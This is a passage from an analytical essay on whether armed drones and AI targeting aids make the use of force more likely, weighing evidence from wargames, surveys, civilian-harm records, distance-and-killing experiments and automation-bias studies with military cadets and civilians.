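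Lower casualties may be only part of the explanation. Chávez and Gannon point out that advanced weapons also give presidents more control over an operation and over what the public hears about it. A president can't direct how soldiers enter an enemy-held city, but can order a particular drone strike. Obama personally approved each new name on the list of people to be killed. With drones, political leaders can thus take on the job of approving individual targets, which otherwise falls to commanders.

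Chávez and Gannon also found that the more Americans had recently died, the less advanced the means used in an operation tended to be, which fear of casualties alone does not explain. They suspect that this reflects wars in which soldiers were already fighting in large numbers and the army kept replacing its losses.

A more basic limitation is that Chávez and Gannon's data contain only operations that took place. The data can show whether presidents used drones instead of troops, but not whether they used force more often by sending drones when they would otherwise have done nothing. The data also leave out strikes by the CIA, which carried out a large part of the drone campaign.

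Weapons that pose little risk to soldiers were replacing riskier options before armed drones existed. While planning the response to al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in 1998, Bill Clinton remarked that commandos jumping out of helicopters would frighten the group more than any cruise missile, but the United States fired cruise missiles.

The record on capturing suspects is better evidence that drones led to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. US officials said they would rather capture terrorists than kill them. Yet Sarah Kreps and Paul Lushenko note in Good Authority that between 2011 and 2013, American forces tried to capture high-profile terrorists just three times, while the military carried out 200 drone strikes that killed an estimated 1,000 people, 86 of them civilians. A president without drones seems very unlikely to have ordered 200 raids in three years.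 The military would probably have carried out some of the strikes with jets or cruise missiles instead, but others would probably not have happened.

That inference has gaps. Capture may have been impossible in many of these places, or more dangerous than a missile strike for both soldiers and bystanders. An increase in strikes also does not by itself show that force was overused, because the totals do not measure how good the evidence was for each target.

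Drones could also draw leaders into conflicts by showing them more. CNAS (2018) warned that drones let American policymakers watch places they otherwise could not, and that this may pull them into tactical decisions or into interventions that do not merit American involvement. If so, drones could increase the use of force even when leaders are not thinking about casualties, and unarmed drones might do so too.

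Comparing countries could help separate the effect of drones from the habits of American presidents. The survey *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* argues that armed drones make some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants. This fits the electoral explanation, since leaders who answer to voters have the most to gain from avoiding military deaths. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* compares 18 countries, but it examines whether drone programmes reduce terrorism, which a programme could do with many strikes or few. Governments facing insurgents or border disputes also have more reason to buy drones and would be more likely to use force even without them, so any comparison has to account for those threats.

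### After an aircraft is shot down

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses the two incidents to introduce the idea of remote-controlled restraint. In this account, a government that loses a machine is less angry than one that loses people, and has less need to show that attacks on it will be punished. It should therefore retaliate more mildly, which could stop a crisis from growing.

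Lin-Greenberg tested this with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team played a US military planning cell with 30 minutes to advise a commander. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a similar kind of aircraft with a crew, and that all four people on board had died.

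None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. One moved later flights further from the border, and another proposed fighter escorts, a complaint to the United Nations and a threat of force if it happened again. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. The mildest plan was to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace. The other two teams also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, at the risk of losing more people.

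There were only seven games, but the result is unlikely to be a fluke. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that recommended strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. The games can't show whether the teams were reacting to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft itself, because the two happened together. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 US military officers and varied what had happened to the pilot. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

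The players were advising a commander, and no opposing team responded to their moves. An elected leader might care more about public anger, or might be more willing to leave an incident unanswered. The one comparable case that reached a president supports the theory. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a strike.

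A country that keeps losing drones may eventually decide that it has to retaliate. Three of the four teams that lost a drone already worried about looking weak. In the CNAS experiment, people who had served in the armed forces were more willing than others to retaliate for a lost drone, though not for a lost crew. Perhaps they saw the attack as hostile whether or not anyone died.

Drones may also be shot down more often, because attacking one is safer if it rarely brings retaliation. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players were more willing to shoot down an intruding drone than a crewed aircraft, and the Americans in the CNAS experiment felt the same way.

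| Action approved by Americans in the CNAS experiment | If the aircraft is a drone | If it has a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Send an aircraft into disputed territory | 52% | 42% |
| Shoot down an aircraft the other side has sent | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next one the other side sends | 23% | 64% |

Indian respondents, like Americans, were more inclined to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and more inclined to retaliate for a lost crew than for a lost drone, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were also much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. CNAS suggests that people used to incidents along the border with Pakistan may be less hesitant about a confrontation. The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games may therefore be partly a habit of countries that fight far from home.

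### More fights, smaller fights

*Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation (2019), argues that drones lead states to start military operations more often in a crisis but make those operations less likely to escalate. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) develops this theory with wargames, surveys and the history of American and Israeli drone operations. It gives three reasons for the lower risk of escalation: drones gather intelligence that can prevent a more serious conflict, drone attacks offend the target state's honour less, and leaders react more calmly when they lose a drone. According to the publisher's description, the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than commonly argued.

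That claim is too strong, because even if each operation is less likely to escalate, total escalations could rise if governments launch enough additional operations. The CNAS figures allow a rough calculation. If the percentages in the table were the probabilities that governments would act, 100 disputes would lead to 42 flights, 19 shootdowns and 12 retaliations with crewed aircraft, and 52 flights, 37 shootdowns and 9 retaliations with drones. Drones would lead to fewer retaliations even though the number of shootdowns would nearly double, and none of the 37 lost aircraft would have anyone aboard.

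The advantage disappears if governments fly drones about 1.7 times as often as they would have flown crewed aircraft. The survey implies a ratio of only 1.2, but respondents considered a single decision with a 50 percent chance of losing the aircraft, and a government with a large fleet of cheap drones may send them every day. Public approval also isn't the same as the probability that a government will give the order. The calculation therefore shows how the two effects trade off, but not which is larger in practice.

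It also leaves out most of the people drones have killed. The wargames and surveys on escalation concern a state that has lost an aircraft to another state. In Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, American drones mainly attacked militants who could seldom shoot them down and had no air force to retaliate with. Those strikes carried little risk of escalation between states, so restraint after losing a drone could not make up for the deaths from additional strikes.

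Even between states, the games covered only a narrow set of events, and the aircraft in the scenario was unarmed. People whose relatives die in a drone strike may not care that the aircraft had no pilot, although *The Remote Revolution* argues that their government will take less offence. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* points to wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine in which armed drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive part, and argues that simple drones make conflict tempting and cheap. Drones could well calm the incidents that Lin-Greenberg studied and still make it easier to start a war deliberately.

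Adding up these effects would require a common measure, such as deaths, and an estimate of how many operations would not have happened without drones. Neither the surveys nor the wargames provide that estimate. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whose argument Walsh and Schulzke discuss, expect drones to bring more small wars and fewer large ones. If they are right, total deaths could rise or fall. A hundred extra strikes that each kill five people would cause 500 deaths, and preventing one war could save many times that many lives. The data include the extra strikes, at least roughly, but not any wars that drones prevented.

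### Whether a lower threshold is bad

Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu accept that drones make it easier to go to war but, as Walsh and Schulzke recount, argue that "the bug is in fact a feature" when the purpose is humanitarian. A government that intervenes to stop a massacre abroad gains little for its own citizens and may lose soldiers, so voters resist, and people die whom an intervention might have saved. If drones remove the risk to soldiers, governments may intervene more often in cases where they should have been intervening already.

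The argument is sound but limited. A leader can set the strike threshold too high as well as too low. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a leader who counts only a fifth of the good and harm done to foreigners would never risk a crew to help them, however certain the target, but might send a drone. Fear of losing soldiers is also a poor test of whether a war is just, because it discourages dangerous rescues and permits unjust attacks on people who cannot shoot back.

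It is unclear whether drones would lead to more humanitarian interventions. In Walsh and Schulzke's 12 stories, the attack to stop atrocities had little support whatever the weapon, although support was higher for drones than for ground troops. The estimated difference between drones and crewed aircraft for this mission was practically zero. If voters are reluctant mostly because they doubt that a foreign emergency is America's business, removing the remaining risk to pilots will not change many minds.

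Drones may also be poorly suited to protecting civilians. They helped destroy bases and vehicles in Libya in 2011, when the United States and its allies intervened against Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but they can't stand between a militia and a village or stay to keep order afterwards. A government that would otherwise have sent peacekeepers might send drones instead and protect fewer people.

Other philosophers think that removing the risk changes the moral character of the fighting. Walsh and Schulzke describe Kahn's argument about the "paradox of riskless warfare", which holds that fighting is only war if both sides put each other at risk. On this view, a government that kills people who cannot threaten its forces needs a different justification from the one soldiers ordinarily have. The objection doesn't rule out a drone strike that stops a massacre, because the people it kills are threatening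 someone else, but it makes the evidence about what they are doing more important. Grégoire Chamayou worries that if soldiers are out of reach, their enemies may attack civilians instead, which would shift the risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

The most serious difficulty for Beauchamp and Savulescu is that drones make bad wars easier as well as good ones. Using drones instead of ground troops raised support about as much for propping up a friendly government or protecting oil tankers as for stopping atrocities. Walsh and Schulzke therefore argue that the moral question is which wars drones make easier, and that the answer depends on the leaders who order the wars and the citizens who judge the reasons given. Counterterrorism was the most popular purpose with every weapon, so a leader who wants support for some other war has an incentive to misrepresent it as a fight against terrorists.

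## Whether distance makes operators more willing to kill

The worry about operators is that killing someone on a screen may be psychologically easier than killing someone nearby. The electoral reasons for preferring drones don't apply to operators. "Distance" in this argument combines three things that often vary separately: the miles between operator and target, the operator's safety from attack, and how much of the victim the operator sees.

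| Person firing | Physical distance | Danger to them | What they see of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry soldier in a street | Metres | High | A lot, but perhaps for seconds |
| Pilot of a fighter jet | Miles | Some | Usually little |
| Crew launching a cruise missile from a ship | Hundreds of miles | Low | Nothing |
| Drone operator | Often thousands of miles | Almost none | Hours or days of video |

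A missile crew and a drone crew are both far from their targets and fairly safe, but only the drone crew might watch a man eat with his family before killing him. Ward (2019), a US Air Force officer who defends the use of drones, argues in *RPA Ethics* that watching targets for long periods gives drone pilots a familiarity with them that other pilots never develop.

### Grossman, Milgram and the case against distance

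Dave Grossman, a retired US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argued that most people strongly resist killing and that the resistance weakens with distance. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman tied moral inhibition more generally to physical closeness. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes how the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied a similar idea to drones, arguing that soldiers fighting hand to hand find it harder to kill because they recognise the opponent as a person like themselves.

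The best-known experimental support comes from Stanley Milgram, who in the 1960s ordered participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. When the victim was in another room and could be heard only pounding on the wall, 65% of participants went on to the maximum shock, compared with 30% when they had to hold the victim's hand down on a metal plate.

In Milgram's experiments, the victim was never more than a few metres away, and the participants were never in danger. The result is therefore about the effect of seeing, hearing and touching the victim. It can't show that an operator in Nevada will kill more readily than one at a base near the battlefield, or that safety makes people callous.

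### The ladybug experiments

In *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017), the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used insects to test remote killing directly. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the design. Each of 317 students had 10 ladybugs in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all 10. Some sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from a different room over a video link, and half of them believed it was on the other side of the country. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

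CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that students in another room killed more ladybugs than students beside the machine. Believing the machine was thousands of miles away made no significant further difference, which surprised Rutchick.

The evidence that distance increases killing is weaker than the headlines suggested. Katz, McManus and colleagues, including Rutchick, repeated the experiment in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026). They analysed data from 205 students, after excluding 10 who had seen through the deception.

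| Average result | Same room | Another room |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybugs "killed", including the required two | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Negative feeling about the task (1 to 9) | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Felt distance from the machine and insects (1 to 9) | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The differences in feeling are statistically significant, but the difference in killing is not (p = 0.19). Katz and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a moderate effect, about twice the size of the one they observed, so they could easily have missed a small one. The result is compatible with either no effect on killing or a modest increase.

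Katz and colleagues suggest that remoteness increased killing indirectly, by making people feel less bad. Students who reported less negative feeling did kill more, but they filled in the questionnaire afterwards. And because the experiment randomly assigned only the room, the link between feeling and killing could reflect differences between people. For example, a student who hates killing ladybugs will probably kill few and feel bad about it in either room.

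The team also asked why remoteness changed how people felt. Remote students felt further away, and this partly accounted for their milder feelings. They did not think about the task significantly more abstractly, rate its benefits higher or find it less vivid. Someone watching by video misses sounds and sensations that a person in the room gets, which may be why the video link made the machine feel distant even when it was next door.

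Insects are a weak substitute for people, and a student testing a machine has no enemy, orders or comrades. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* partly defends insect experiments on the grounds that killing a bug is irreversible, unlike giving a non-lethal shock, although it is probably less distressing than torturing a person. A more basic problem for the question of overuse is that the experiments had no wrong targets, so they measure willingness to kill, not care in choosing whom to kill. An operator could be willing to fire at a confirmed gunman and still insist on good evidence before firing.

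*The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) did include wrong targets. Fifteen people played a game in which soldiers and civilians appeared for one second in a virtual desert, and had to shoot only the soldiers. They saw the figures either from about two metres away or from high above. Another 15 saw the same figures but only had to spot the soldiers. The view from above made no significant difference to speed or errors, and everyone's error rate stayed below 4%. Electrical recordings from the brain suggested that the shooters were less alert when looking from above, but the spotters showed no such difference.

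That may be an early sign of weaker moral engagement, as Petras and colleagues argue. However, the brain signal they had originally chosen to measure moral conflict changed with viewpoint in both groups, so the change was not specific to shooting. Telling a uniform from jeans is also far easier than telling a militant from a farmer, so carelessness was unlikely to show up as mistakes.

### What watching does to drone crews

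If drone crews suffer from killing, they are evidently not indifferent to it. Their reported rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) are lower than those of troops in close combat but well above zero. In a US Air Force study by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, cited by Petras and colleagues, 4% of drone operators screened positive for a high risk of PTSD, compared with estimates of 12% to 17% for Iraq and Afghanistan veterans who had been in close combat. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of US Army drone operators that found a rate of 8.2% within 24 months, compared with 10% to 18% for deployed combat troops.

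Xue and colleagues nevertheless write that PTSD rates among drone operators are comparable to, and sometimes higher than, those among certain combat troops. The figures they cite don't support this as a general claim. Xue and colleagues do give reasons why the reported rate for drone crews could be an underestimate, including stigma and diagnostic criteria that emphasise direct exposure to danger.

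Pilots of crewed aircraft are a closer comparison for drone pilots, because they also kill from a distance but take some physical risk. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of both groups in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011. They found similar rates of diagnosed mental disorders, and both groups had lower rates than people in other Air Force jobs. Records up to 2019 show the same low rates among pilots. Sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, who work with drone pilots, had about the same overall rate of mental and behavioural diagnoses as the rest of the Air Force but a 32% higher rate of PTSD.

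Pilots' low rates of psychiatric diagnosis are poor evidence that killing leaves them untroubled, or that close watching harms them less than it harms the people who aim the cameras. A pilot who receives a diagnosis stops flying, at least for a time, and so has a strong reason to hide symptoms. Pilots also pass stricter medical tests to begin with.

Much of the strain on drone crews has little to do with killing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress* describes an Air Force survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011. Nearly half reported high stress, which they linked more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. The Air Force's surgeon general later named fatigue, not PTSD, as the main concern in drone and intelligence work, according to the magazine's *Addressing Medical Concerns by Mission*.

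Distress could produce restraint if operators expected to feel terrible after a wrongful strike and took more care to avoid one. But an operator distressed by every killing, justified or not, would have a reason to fire less often without any particular reason to check targets more carefully, and exhaustion from night shifts may make operators check less carefully.

Several weeks after an insect-killing task, participants in a study by Choi, Mcmanus and colleagues (2017) remembered killing fewer insects, and feeling more troubled, than they had at the time. Drone veterans could be misremembering their reluctance in the same way, though nobody has tested this. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 orders a new study of PTSD, moral injury and burnout in drone crews. To learn about restraint, researchers would also have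 to compare crews' distress with the strikes they carried out or refused.

### How danger causes mistakes

There is a good argument that safety should make operators more careful. A drone crew can wait to be sure that a person in a window is armed, while a soldier at the scene who waits may be killed before finding out.

Personal danger could lower the strike threshold substantially. In the earlier illustrative example, a correct strike is worth 1 unit and a wrongful one does 9 units of harm, so a supervisor who feels a fifth of that harm will fire once the probability that the strike is correct reaches 0.64. If leaving a real attacker alone also exposes a soldier to 5 units of harm, because the attacker might kill them, the threshold for a soldier who feels the same fifth falls to 1.8/7.8, or 0.23. Even a soldier who felt all the harm to strangers would fire at 0.60 instead of 0.90. Some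 of that reduction is reasonable, since the soldier's life counts too, but more of the people shot will be the wrong ones. Taking the shooter out of danger removes this reason to fire on weak evidence.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a first-hand example of a mistake under fire. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and snipers and machine gunners reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Danger and exhaustion may well have contributed, but every source of information also agreed, so a rested commander in a safe room might have made the same decision.

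Ward says that drone pilots use their safety as the argument predicts, by waiting until civilians leave the area and sometimes diverting a missile already in flight. Ward also flatly denies that drones cause more collateral damage than other weapons, mainly because the aircraft can stay overhead for a long time, carry good cameras and fire small weapons, but records of actual strikes are less reassuring.

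### Civilian harm from drones and crewed aircraft

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, used classified military data to compare drone attacks with attacks by crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. A drone attack was ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes Lewis explaining that this figure, which people often misread, is a rate per attack. Drones did not necessarily harm more civilians in total, because the two kinds of aircraft carried out very different numbers of attacks. When an attack did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was similar for both. Lewis also cautioned that the ratio applied to one country at one time.

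Lewis (2014), in *Improving Lethal Action*, attributes the difference mainly to training and organisation. Drone operators and image analysts lacked training in recognising ordinary patterns of life, telling civilians from combatants, and waiting. The people involved in a strike worked in several places, and sometimes one of them had information that would have stopped it. Crews also had a poor view of the area around the target. They chose small weapons to protect bystanders, but these sometimes failed to kill the target the first time, and a second shot could hit people who had come to help.

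Lewis concludes that the higher rate was "not an inherent limitation of drones". That is plausible, but the analysis looked for causes in incidents that had harmed civilians. It did not test whether equally trained crews would have done equally well at different distances. Drones and jets may also have flown different kinds of missions, which the published ratio does not adjust for.

Other comparisons point the same way but are weaker. For Yemen, Lewis used press-based records compiled by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Civilians died in 19 of 69 confirmed drone strikes (27.5%) and in 8 of 107 other operations (7.5%). The "other" group may include drone strikes that nobody could confirm. If journalists investigated more thoroughly when civilians died, they would have been more likely to confirm that a drone was responsible for those attacks, which would exaggerate the gap.

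In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf estimate that drone strikes were about 30 times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft. They took the two sets of figures from different campaigns and organisations, and acknowledge that no available source is wholly reliable. The ratio therefore reflects differences in targets, rules and counting methods as well as in aircraft.

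Changes within drone campaigns are better evidence about the effect of distance. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* found that the share of strikes there that harmed civilians fell over several years, and fell sharply in 2013. In Yemen, Lewis found that the rate rose in 2013 and 2014. Drone crews were no closer to the victims, and in no more danger, when the rate was low. Distance might still have raised the rate in both countries, but something else must explain why it fell in Pakistan and rose in Yemen.

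### One video, two readings

A strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, which Lewis reconstructs from the military investigation, nearly allows a comparison of people at the same distance. A US special forces team expected an attack. A Predator drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours, and analysts at Hurlburt in Florida examined the video. Both groups were thousands of miles away, safe and looking at the same images.

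The analysts and the crew read the images differently. The analysts reported children, whom they also called adolescents, but the crew described them to the team on the ground as teenagers and later as "military aged males". The analysts thought the vehicles were leaving the area, while the crew suggested that they might be circling round to attack. One crew member said, "That truck would make a beautiful target." The crew also said the analysts had seen two weapons in one vehicle, though the analysts had never reported this.

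Training and role might explain that disagreement, but distance and personal safety cannot. The analysts had learned to interpret such video and the crew had not, yet only the crew could speak to the soldiers. The crew was also trying to protect those soldiers, so it felt pressure from the danger they faced even though it was safe in Nevada. That pressure was a poor reason to hurry, because the vehicles were about 12 km from the team and the investigation found no urgent need to attack. Commanders were already considering using helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was inside.

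Instead, two helicopters fired on them, relying on the drone crew's description. The attack killed between 15 and 21 civilians. The helicopter pilots, who were much closer and more exposed than the drone crew in Nevada, stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually meant women. Seeing that detail for a few seconds stopped the attack, which hours of drone video had not prevented.

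Of the three kinds of distance, the evidence for an effect on killing is therefore strongest for how much of the victim an operator sees. Milgram's participants held back more when they had closer contact with the victim, and there is weaker evidence that Rutchick's students did too. Greater physical distance made no detectable difference in Rutchick's experiment. None of these experiments varied the shooter's safety, which could encourage patience or remove a reason for caution.

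But watching for a long time is not enough to prevent mistakes, as Uruzgan and the 2021 strike in Kabul showed. An operator who expects to see fighters can watch a family for hours and mistake them for fighters. Someone who approves an AI's recommendation may be just as safe as a drone crew and see far less, perhaps a still image or a point on a map. The drone evidence gives some reason to fear that this combination would weaken restraint, but it comes from people who were watching video, not approving a machine's recommendations.

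## When people accept wrong advice from an AI about a target

A supervisor can trust an AI's advice about a target too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting its correct advice. Several research groups have looked for these errors in experiments with simulated military targets, some with future officers as participants.

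Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because no alert appeared. A commander who approves a strike on a farmer's truck because software labelled it a rocket launcher makes an error of commission. It would be an error of omission to take the lack of a warning as clearance to fire on a real launcher that stands beside a clinic.

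Either bias can lead to a wrongful strike or prevent a justified one, depending on what the advice was.

| The AI's label | If the supervisor accepts it | If the supervisor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian wrongly labelled an enemy | Wrongful strike (automation bias) | No strike |
| Enemy wrongly labelled a civilian | Enemy escapes (automation bias) | Strike on a valid target |
| Civilian correctly labelled | No strike | Wrongful strike (algorithm aversion) |
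| Enemy correctly labelled | Strike on a valid target | Enemy escapes (algorithm aversion) |

Distrusting the machine can therefore also lead to mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement.

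### Why a more accurate aid can lead to more errors

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected few of the failures of a highly reliable system. Someone who has seen 99 good recommendations has little reason to examine the hundredth closely, and has had almost no practice at spotting a bad one. Self-interest also discourages checking because, under the checking condition described earlier, supervisors gain less from checking as errors become rarer.

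When an AI improves, its supervisor may accept a larger share of its wrong advice but approve fewer wrongful strikes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its supervisor accepts 30 of the wrong ones. A better AI gets only 20 wrong, and the supervisor, now relaxed, accepts 18 of them. The share of wrong advice accepted has risen from 30% to 90%, but wrongful strikes have fallen from 30 to 18. Wrongful strikes can also rise, as in the earlier example of a supervisor who stopped checking. Experiments usually measure the share of wrong advice that people accept, which does not by itself show whether an army would do more harm with the better system.

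The form of the advice also matters. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) in which people performed a simulated command-and-control task with highly reliable but imperfect aids. Participants made fewer correct decisions when the aid recommended what to do than when it only organised the information. Salatino and colleagues conclude from such work that recommendations help more than information when they are right and do more damage when they are wrong.

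### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on advice about military targets. It surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right.

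Ten real rounds followed, in which participants had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was obscured. In some rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the answer or switch. In some of these rounds, they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and in others that it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn varied all this at random from round to round, including whether the advice was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

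People changed their minds in 23% of the rounds with advice, most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. If the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow an AI than a person. Those who had done well in practice switched less. After advice from an AI, participants with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

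Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index, and estimated how likely people at each level were to switch their answer after an AI's advice. The probability was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

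That curve doesn't show who made the most mistakes, because switching was sometimes the right thing to do. The figure for the top of the index also rests on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A further analysis of people who had done badly in practice is more informative about mistakes. As their AI background increased, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The advice was right only half the time, so people with the least AI background gained nothing from it, while those with the most seemed able to tell good advice from bad.

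Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly stand in for the junior personnel who would do this job, because they see no reason to think the two groups would perform the task differently. The practice scores cast doubt on that, since participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five and guessing would have produced 2.5. Most had hardly learned the task, whereas an air-defence operator would have trained for it.

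### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets averaged 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public sample.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups such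 as age, sex and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was about equally common in the two groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and far more common than automation bias. This result is much less convincing. The analysis covered 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would have produced, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of these rounds, and the paper counts 229 of them as rejections because the cadet did not switch. But a cadet whose first answer was right had no reason to switch. If cadets' first answers were about as accurate as they were during practice, the cadet agreed with the AI in nearly 200 of the 229 "rejections".

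The public's first answers were wrong more often, so more of its apparent rejections of the AI's advice were probably real. The groups could therefore differ greatly despite having similar totals. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, may have helped. But in their statistical model, AI background, practice scores and attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whether a participant would follow wrong advice. The difference may instead come from selection, motivation or a habit of sticking to decisions. The paper's figures for how often people changed their answers overall are inconsistent, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its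 tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. On either set of figures, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. A general reluctance to change answers would help cadets resist bad advice, but it would also lead them to miss some good advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and whether it was human or an AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as justified confidence. Relying on test results is sensible if they are honest and relevant, but the "well tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other. An officer who trusts tested systems could be misled by one that passed its tests on different terrain or against a different enemy. The public's response to human and AI advice did not differ significantly either, so some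 of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

The comparison has other limits. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because the task needs no knowledge of technology, but three years of using such tools could have changed how the cadets treated advice. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. No participant stood to lose anything by misidentifying an aircraft. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

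### Random advice about whether to kill

In two experiments with civilians, people followed bad advice far more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to imagine operating an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. After hearing a robot's opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

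The robot's advice was random. In the first experiment, 135 people worked in a laboratory with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. In the second, 423 people worked online with one of three virtual robots. Participants were told that the robot could make mistakes, and they received no feedback on who had been right.

| When the robot's advice contradicted the participant | Laboratory | Online |
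|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing that followed from it | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after contradictory advice | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The loss of accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot's advice contradicted the participant. In the laboratory, those were half of all rounds, and people almost never changed an answer that the robot had confirmed, so the 18-point loss in contradicted rounds lowered their accuracy over all rounds by about nine points.

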